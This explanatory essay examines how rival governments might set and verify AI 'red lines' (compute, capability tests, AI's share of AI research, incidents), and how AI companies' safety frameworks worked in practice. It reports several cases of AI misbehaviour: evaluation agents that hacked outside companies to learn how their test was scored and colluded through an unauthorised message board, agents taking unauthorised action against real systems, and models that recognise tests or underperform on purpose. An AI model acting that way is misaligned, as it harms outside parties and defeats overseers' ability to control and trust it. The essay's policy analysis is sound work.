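The most conspicuous place to draw a red line is at the first unaided success, because it marks the change from no successes to some. A line at 60% on a benchmark marks no such change. Benchmarks usually rank models in a sensible order, but a few points can represent a large gain in real ability or hardly any, so two governments could agree on the score and still disagree about whether anything important had changed.

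The result also depends on how the model is tested. The same model may fail with basic tools and succeed with better ones, more time or another round of training. GPT-4o and o1 differed by 15.5 points despite nearly equal losses, so a government that tested a model straight after pretraining could badly underestimate what it could later do. A developer trying to stay under the line could test early, supply poor tools or train the model to fail the tested tasks. A misaligned model might also hold back without being trained to. How well testers can detect this, and how much chance affects their results, are questions about detection more than about what to measure.

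Rivals would also find it difficult to share a test. A detailed test of an AI's ability to make pathogens would itself show people how to make them, and a hacking test might reveal which security weaknesses a government knew about. Washington and Beijing would each have reason to keep the best tests secret, but neither would readily accept results from a test it could not inspect.

### The share of AI research done by AI

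Kaplan wrote that people must avoid recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) without human oversight. The share of AI research that AI already does would be the most direct measure of how close this is. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate.

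An estimate of AI's share of the work depends on how work is measured. Suppose a laboratory completes 100 tasks. AI does 60 that would have taken a person an hour each, and people do 40 that take ten hours each. AI has done 60% of the tasks but only 13% of the work measured in hours. A company near a limit could change the result by dividing its projects into tasks differently, or by having an employee formally lead work that an AI system had planned and carried out.

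The share is also a poor guide to speed. If it is measured by the time people would have needed, and the AI does its part instantly, research goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast, where s is the share. That is about 1.35 times as fast at 26%, 10 times at 90% and 20 times at 95%. A five-point error in the share hardly matters at the low end but can double the estimated speed near the top. The formula assumes that the human part stays the same and cannot overlap with the rest, which is too simple for a real laboratory.

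Measuring the speed-up directly may be better. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues suggested watching for when AI makes AI researchers ten times as productive. This measure is closer to the danger, but a company would need to know how fast its researchers would have worked without AI, which gets harder to establish once they all use it.

The two countries may not fear an intelligence explosion equally. A professor in China told Field and colleagues that users of the social network Weibo thought one was impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies cared mainly about applications. Field and colleagues call their international comparisons speculative, and they conducted the interviews a year before Anthropic's estimate. But a government that does not believe in an intelligence explosion has little reason to stop its companies because of a percentage.

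### Incidents and forbidden uses

Governments could base a red line on the number of AI incidents that have already happened. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. More people used AI in 2025 and more journalists wrote about it, so the rise does not show that the systems became more dangerous. Events inside laboratories are more informative. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people.

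A trigger based on incidents relies on events that have actually happened, so the two sides need not argue over whether a test score represents a real danger. But it comes too late for any danger that isn't preceded by a smaller incident. It also penalises companies for disclosing incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins in July. If doing so had obliged every company in two countries to stop training, they would have had much more reason to keep quiet or to describe the episodes as tests that went slightly wrong.

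A rival could also avoid crossing a red line by causing several small incidents instead of one large one. Gomez and colleagues, whom the twenty-jurisdiction study cites, compared the reporting rules in California's law and the EU's AI Act. They found that neither has a way to count related incidents together when each falls below the threshold, a duty to report near misses, or a route for escalating a case because its harm would be irreversible. Ten moderate break-ins could therefore stay below a line that one large break-in would cross, much as a state can defeat a deterrent threat by advancing in small steps.

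Forbidden uses are the easiest red lines to define by an obvious limit. "No AI may launch a nuclear weapon" has the simplicity that Schelling admired in "no gas". By the same study's count, the twenty jurisdictions restrict how a system is used nearly four times as often as they restrict its capabilities.

None of these jurisdictions, which include the European Union, Brazil and Kenya, has a frontier developer, so most of them have little control over how companies build the models. Their rules are also fairly weak, since only 22% of the provisions in the study are in binding law and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires a developer to evaluate its model. According to the study, a jurisdiction generally cannot enforce a ban on uses until somebody has done harm.

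The United States and China have frontier developers and could act earlier. But a ban on uses alone would still let each build the capability, and neither could easily check whether the other's military was complying. Software has no launch site to photograph, and a government can formally leave a decision to a human officer while giving the officer only a few seconds to approve it.

### How the candidates compare

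The entries below are rough judgements about how each measure would fare between two rival states.

| Measure | Arbitrary? | Imprecise? | Incomplete? | Unverifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes; 10²⁶ is just a round number | Slightly; the sides must agree which runs count | Badly; better algorithms and longer reasoning escape it | Least of the six; big runs need big buildings |
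| Perplexity | Yes; nobody knows the dangerous value | Only if the rule leaves the text or scoring open | Yes; it misses reinforcement learning | Hard; inspectors need the model as it was after pretraining |
| Dangerous capabilities | Less so at the first unaided success | Often; tools and time change the result | Partly; testers find only what they look for | Hard; inspectors need the model and an honest test |
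| AI's share of AI research | Yes; 26% is much like 30% | Badly; there is no agreed unit of work | Partly; it misses misuse by people | Very hard; the evidence is inside companies |
| Incidents | Somewhat; severity is a matter of degree | Yes, if the rule says "serious" | Badly; it misses dangers that give no warning | Mixed; public harm is visible but near misses are not |
| Forbidden uses | Least of the six; "none" is an obvious limit | Somewhat; "human control" is open to argument | Yes; a state can build the capability and wait | Very hard for military software |

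Compute is the easiest measure to check, but it is among the least connected to the danger. Dangerous capabilities and the share of research are more closely connected to the danger but harder to define or check. Several of the AI researchers interviewed in 2025 had expected this trade-off.

### The specification problem

Field and colleagues call this gap between a precise threshold and the danger it is meant to mark the "specification problem". "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the feared event well, but nobody can measure it as it stands. A benchmark score is measurable, but a model can reach it without bringing that event any closer.

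Of the 25 interviewees, seven were researchers at frontier AI companies, four were researchers who had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profit organisations. Even those who supported red lines saw practical problems. The exact balance between supporters and sceptics deserves little weight, because Field and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to sort the transcripts by position and left out people who expressed no clear view.

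One researcher at a frontier company expected verification to be "a nightmare". Others thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or an unjustifiable amount of surveillance. Self-improvement is also hard to distinguish from ordinary engineering, since programmers have long used software that automatically speeds up other software.

Another frontier researcher doubted that anyone could choose a sensible threshold in advance, because AI might reach it and the result might be "not that big of a deal". Anthropic's estimate gives this view some support. If two governments had agreed in 2025 to stop when AI led a quarter of the research at any leading company, they would have had to stop in August 2026, and people who study these risks would still disagree about whether that was the right moment. A supporter of red lines could answer that it is better to stop early and lose some months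 of progress than to wait until a stop might be impossible to carry out.

A former frontier researcher described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That trustworthiness is probably the best argument for a crude measure between rivals. A panel of experts could reach a wiser judgement by weighing perplexity, test results and incidents together than by relying on any single number, but Washington and Beijing would each suspect the other's experts. They might accept a count of operations that both knew to be a poor proxy, as Nixon and Brezhnev accepted a 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests.

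Almost all the interviewees favoured some form of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds. One said, "I'd rather see mandatory reporting and monitoring than hard red lines". Reporting alone would not oblige either country to stop, but it could start sooner because the two governments would not first have to agree on how much automation is too much. A few years of reports would also give them a better basis for setting a threshold.

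## How would a government know that an AI line had been crossed?

A government that can test a model has to decide how far to trust the result, but a rival's secret model is a harder problem because the government may not know it exists. Cold War seismologists misjudged the size of Soviet explosions, though they received a signal from every large one. A data centre emits no comparable signal when a model finishes training.

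### What a test score can miss

The time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025, is the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs the model six times on each task, and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

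A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The latest figures come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour. The paper's full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

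Saturation is one reason a test may fail to show whether a model has crossed a line. When the best models pass nearly all of a test, it can't measure how much further they could go. By May 2026, METR warned that its estimates of the length of tasks models can complete, measured in human working time, were unreliable above 16 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range likely to contain the true value) from 5.3 to 66 hours. If two governments had drawn a line at 24 hours, they could not have determined from that test which side the model was on. Longer tasks help, but timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of expert work.

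Noisy readings can mislead specialists too. In January Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by year's end. In March she decided her forecasts had been much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation. Changing the tasks affects it more. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Governments could therefore be fairly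 sure that horizons were growing fast, but much less sure whether a particular model was above a given threshold.

A score understates a model's ability if the testers don't do enough to draw it out. METR first tries different set-ups on a small group of tasks and has people check suspicious runs for cheating, so an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. A government that rushed the test could miss abilities that a determined user would soon find. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it, so a model that fails may still have the ability.

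Scores can also overstate ability, because test tasks are tidier than real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that score highest on Epoch's own capability index. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful.

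In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data on work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the inferred horizons 33 and 41 times as long. The inferred horizons are extrapolations, not METR's own measurements, so the gap is stronger evidence against the forecasters' methods than against METR's.

How well a test score shows that a line has been crossed depends on the line. Breaking into a network is a task with a checkable result, so a good hacking score is fairly direct evidence of danger. A good coding score is weaker evidence that a model could run a research programme.

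### The argument over Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, specialists disagreed about whether AI's hacking ability had jumped at all. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model and found it a step up over earlier ones, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, the journalist Tom Quinn reported.

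Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who found the claims "overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, answered critics of his alarmed video by calling himself "50/50" on the question. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thought the model was roughly on trend, given its larger size and the time since earlier models, but that its hacking ability had still crossed a frightening threshold. If he was right, negotiators would have to choose between limiting a model's capabilities and limiting how suddenly it gains them.

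Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead.

Part of the dispute arose because some sceptics had mistakenly compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos, which was about as good, rather than with the stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners. Scores on several of the benchmarks were also close to the maximum, which hid the difference between the models.

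Those benchmarks mostly measure how well a model exploits a flaw that is already known. Epoch AI thought the evidence about finding new flaws was much less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also giving away up to $100 million in model usage, so people may have searched harder. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

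If Washington and Beijing had agreed to stop after "a leap in hacking ability", they would have faced most of these arguments. A numerical threshold, such as six months ahead of trend, would not have settled the matter either, because the interval runs from 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI published its review nine weeks after the announcement, and by then Anthropic had released a somewhat stronger successor.

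### Choosing between false alarms and missed crossings

Suppose that Arden and Boral, the invented states, switch to a test of time horizons. They consider a true horizon of 100 hours dangerous and one of 50 hours safe. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that every new model has one or the other, and that 20% are dangerous. Like the American estimates of Soviet yields, the test is accurate to within a factor of two 95% of the time, which is better than METR could do for Opus 4.6.

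They set the threshold at a reading of 70 hours. If the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, a factor of two is 1.96 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is ln 2 / 1.96, or 0.354. A safe model causes a false alarm if its reading is at least 1.4 times the true value, which is ln 1.4 / 0.354, or 0.95, standard deviations too high. This happens about 17% of the time. A dangerous model goes undetected if its reading is below 0.7 of the true value, which happens about 16% of the time.

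The table applies the same calculation to three thresholds and 1,000 new models, of which 800 are safe and 200 are dangerous.

| Threshold | False alarms | Missed crossings | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 400 | 5 | 67% |
| 70 hours | 137 | 31 | 45% |
| 100 hours | 20 | 100 | 17% |

Lowering the threshold from 100 hours to 50 prevents 95 missed crossings and adds 380 false alarms. Moving the threshold can't reduce both errors, so the choice depends on how bad a missed crossing is compared with a false alarm. Of these three thresholds, 100 hours is best if a missed crossing is less than about 1.7 times as bad, and 50 hours is best if it is more than about ten times as bad. A state whose companies are ahead probably loses more from an unnecessary halt, so Arden and Boral could want different thresholds even if both fully trusted the test.

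Two governments could also disagree about what an alarm means. With a threshold of 70 hours, 55% of alarms are real if 20% of new models are dangerous. A government that had put that share at 5% should conclude from the same alarm that the model has about a 21% chance of being dangerous, while one that had put it at 50% should conclude that the chance is about 83%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes how risk models can combine tests, simulated attacks and incidents in this way, and warns that well-calibrated starting estimates are difficult to get from experts. Getting them from experts in two rival states would presumably be even harder.

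Averaging four independent readings on the logarithmic scale would bring both error rates at the 70-hour threshold below 3%. But if every reading were too low by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, a dangerous model would typically score 43 hours, and a single test would miss it about 91% of the time. The average of four tests would miss it more than 99% of the time, because it would usually be closer to 43 hours than a single reading would.

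### What changes during an inquiry

A government that doubts a result will want to investigate. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they would grow about 3.2-fold during a six-month inquiry. The best public models would go from 27 hours to about 86, passing a 70-hour threshold after about five months, before the inquiry ended. With METR's earlier doubling times of 131 and 165 days, the growth would be about 2.6-fold or 2.2-fold.

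The model under investigation may not change in that time, but its developer and the developer's competitors will probably have built better models. Washington and Moscow faced no such deadline in their dispute over the unfinished radar at Krasnoyarsk.

A time horizon 3.2 times as long does not mean a model is 3.2 times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The relationship between task length and difficulty looked steadier for longer tasks, which is some reason to take the recent growth in horizons seriously.

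### When the evaluators are let inside

Better access doesn't necessarily produce a clear answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company but reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the central estimate as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If two governments had agreed to stop when progress doubled, they could not have determined from this estimate whether to stop.

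Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but a rival government would have had to take them largely on trust. That government would be unlikely to get the removed evidence, because its own companies are among the developers that Anthropic does not want to help.

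### What outsiders can see at Horinger

Outsiders can study data centres from above without anyone's permission. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used commercial satellite images and public records to estimate the capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded one zone because it had few cooling towers, and AI servers give off far more heat than ordinary ones.

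That left four buildings. Cottier and Bye used the type, size and number of cooling units on them to estimate how much heat the units could remove. From this, they estimated that the buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment. They also looked for signs that the buildings were running, and three of the four appeared to be. One image seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower, and in another the fans had coloured "ghosts", which meant they were turning.

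Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that chips were installed four months after they were sold. They estimated that about 113,000 chips were working, equivalent to 81,000 (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000) of Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

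This is precise enough to show that the site is far behind Colossus 2, but it reveals little about what Huawei's customers do there. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the chips at Horinger could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 36 days, or 20 to 80 days across the confidence interval. The servers are suited to both training and running models, so an analyst watching the cooling towers throughout could not tell a forbidden training run from heavy chatbot use.

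Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign data centres at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, twelve times the estimate for Horinger, and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Satellites over China would miss all of it, but the foreign owners could record who uses their chips and for how long, so this computing may be easier to check than a site that Huawei runs itself.

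Aerial surveillance can't detect better algorithms or unreleased models. METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, and in May 2026 it had no figure for several recent releases, including GPT-5.5. A government relying on these figures would learn about a secret model only when its developer chose to announce it.

### Could verification be good enough?

Supporters of verification start with chips because training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised ones, few companies can make them, and outsiders can estimate how many those companies produce. For example, in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. Two governments with an agreement could also inspect how each other's chips are used.

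In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check how developers had trained their AI models. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights it was working on, and developers would keep records of their training runs. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, check whether the fingerprints matched the records, and repeat small parts of the training to make sure the records were genuine.

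Sampling works well here because a large training run needs so many chips. Suppose a developer at Horinger hid a run on 5% of the working chips. Inspectors who examined 60 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one chip used in the run (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). The run would need almost two years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the inspectors could come back many times. Using fewer chips would reduce the developer's risk but make the run take even longer.

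Mauricio Baker, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in 2025 that states could eventually combine six largely independent ways to verify compliance. These include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues think imperfect verification can be enough, because a large violation takes months and a cheat would have to defeat every method throughout. They acknowledge that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies.

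A sceptic can still object that inspectors would be counting the wrong thing. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, and experts on both sides could confirm the reading. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who give this example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that AI has no equivalent measurement to reveal harmful behaviour in advance, and that methods for examining a model's internal workings are too immature to convince everyone.

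Progress in algorithms would also shorten a training run on hidden chips. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 3.5 × 10²⁵ in a year. The run hidden on 5% of Horinger's chips would then take a little over eight months instead of almost two years.

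Random sampling also works only if inspectors know where all the chips are. A state could hide some that it bought before the agreement. The confidence interval for Horinger alone is about 100,000 H100-equivalents wide, so outside estimates would probably not reveal that 10,000 were missing.

The supporters make a stronger case that governments could verify a halt than that they could detect the event that should cause one. If Arden and Boral had both promised to stop large training runs, chip inspections could plausibly show whether they had stopped, though the technology would first need some years of work. If they had promised to shut down whole sites, satellite images could provide much of the evidence, because the cooling fans would stop turning. Neither method would show Arden that a model in Boral had reached the threshold. For that, Arden would have to rely on spies, a whistleblower,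 or a report from Boral's government or the company that built the model. The government and the company may both have good reasons to keep quiet.

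## What happened when AI companies reached their own thresholds?

AI companies' experience with their own safety frameworks is the closest thing to a real test of a trigger, although each company restrains only itself and can change its own rules.

The practice spread after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 AI developers signed safety commitments, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recounts. The signatories, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI, promised to say what level of risk they would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

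### Three sets of rules

The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026 with the versions that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in April and September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a threshold | AI doubles the pace of AI progress | A model can break into many well-defended systems unaided | A model helps attackers enough to cause severe extra harm |
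| Who decides | The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group; a board committee can overrule them | Internal Google councils |
| What must follow | Stronger security, monitoring and testing, with public risk reports | Safeguards during development as well as before release, and a halt until the company has specified them | A written safety case, which the councils review before release |

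Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the closest to the one in Arden and Boral's agreement. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model meets the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if it sees or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to accelerate.

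Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If better chips and algorithms normally multiply a developer's effective computing power by 9 in a year, a doubled rate would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress.

Anthropic's own plans for this threshold do not require it to stop training. In the policy, Anthropic also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

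### How the promises changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was much more like a trigger. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. One executive, quoted by Semafor, saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

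Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had said that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the old research threshold, and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic gave competition as the main reason for the rewrite, but a promise to pause is also harder to keep when nobody can tell whether it applies.

Anthropic had made smaller changes earlier, in October 2024. It stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, and made it a "checkpoint" that would prompt more tests. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, after finding that the shorter interval led to rushed work. These explanations were reasonable, but a rival government would have had trouble telling whether the company was learning from experience or gradually weakening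 its commitments.

Anthropic's current policy makes some delays depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can make such an argument, it will match their safeguards, delaying until it has done so. It makes no such commitment for a close race in which one competitor is careless, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

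OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made similar allowances. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind has said its measures may depend on whether others adopt them.

### Restraint without a proven crossing

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, without having established that the model needed them. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In one small trial, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with the model's help as with the internet alone. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out the danger, though it had done so for every earlier model.

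The policy then in force, the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, allowed this. The company could release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so Anthropic had to show that the model was safe enough, and doubt counted in favour of restraint. American officials had reasoned similarly about a rival when they treated a lack of proof of Soviet innocence as evidence of guilt, but Anthropic was judging itself.

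Activating ASL-3 also required little sacrifice from Anthropic. The company had to add filters that blocked conversations about weapons and protect the model's weights better against theft. Customers could still use Opus 4, and Anthropic could still train its successor. Eight days before the release, the company had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the filters, not from a few employees stealing the model.

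The restriction on Mythos Preview in April 2026 was a much larger sacrifice. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix security flaws in their own software. In June it released a model of the same class, Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. No numerical threshold forced the restriction. The four thresholds in Anthropic's policy cover two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research, but not hacking.

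The US government also intervened. According to the Center for American Progress, it applied export controls that took Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The think tank calls this arrangement a secret, de facto licensing system. A government can evidently hold back a model quickly without a public threshold, but outsiders then can't tell what would lead it to do so again.

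### The July break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked outside companies while taking a cybersecurity evaluation. Their targets included Modal Labs and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the agents were trying to get a higher score. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

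Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, and called it the first he had experienced "viscerally". Anthropic, whose own models had hacked outside sites, also paused. Both companies largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. A mutual-restraint trigger is supposed to produce halts in development like these, but each company decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume.

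OpenAI's pause followed an incident, not a test result. When the company later announced GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the highest level of hacking ability, it said that Astra had played no part in exploiting Hugging Face. The agents that did therefore came from models that OpenAI had not placed at that level. If two governments had agreed to halt only when a model reached that level, the July attack would have happened without triggering a halt.

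### The letter on pacing

The open letter asking Washington to support pacing followed later that month. Its more than 1,300 signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

Anthropic replied that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". OpenAI's Pachocki supported coordinating to slow future development "as needed" to build confidence in safety measures. The Center for American Progress notes that neither company announced a formal pause.

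Critics complained of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, and of naivety about China. Some asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop itself. According to the AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), all these criticisms had merit.

In June, Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever continued, so a meaningful pause needed several well-resourced developers and rules on what would start and end it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. OpenAI said that month that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

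The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa did not believe that Anthropic wanted to slow down. "I think he wants to keep going full speed ahead," he said of Amodei in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The companies endorsed the letter and kept training, as a company would whether it sincerely wanted everyone to slow down or only wanted to look responsible.

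### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

OpenAI places a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI used benchmarks and expert judgement to assess Astra.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was at this level, and slowed the model's release to prepare. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold, and the company released the model the same day. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies of it and increased monitoring. The company also limited access to the strongest hacking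 tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could stop a user's task, sometimes by mistake and even when the task was unrelated to hacking.

OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, would have barred the company from developing a model further if its risk was still Critical, the highest level, after safeguards. The 2025 version required a halt only until the company had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI could therefore declare that Astra had reached the Critical level and still offer the model to the public within about a month of the company's first warning.

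The UK's AI Security Institute supported the rating on 1 December. It had tested Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the institute's hardest simulated company network, which had no planted way in. Both models took over the network without help in every completed run and did original security research in the process. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated one level lower, never succeeded.

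The institute switched off the models' safeguards for the test, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results are therefore strong evidence of what the models can do, but little evidence of what OpenAI's safeguards would have let a customer do. They also came three months after Astra's release. An outside body that took this long to confirm that a model had crossed a threshold could not have told two governments when to stop, though it could have told them whether OpenAI's announcement was a false alarm.

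### Outside judgment at Anthropic

Outsiders have some reason to believe a company that announces it has crossed a threshold, because the announcement makes its own product sound dangerous. They have less reason to believe a company that reports low risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued in eight steps that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The first step was that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly.

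METR reviewed this argument on 20 October. Its best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

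METR, an outside reviewer, reached the same conclusion as Anthropic, but METR's main reason becomes weaker with every more capable model. Its review therefore gave readers a sense of how soon the conclusion might no longer hold, which Anthropic's verdict alone did not.

The dispute over the research threshold was closer. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration in AI progress at less than a factor of 2. In a second review, described in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated from the private version of the report that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

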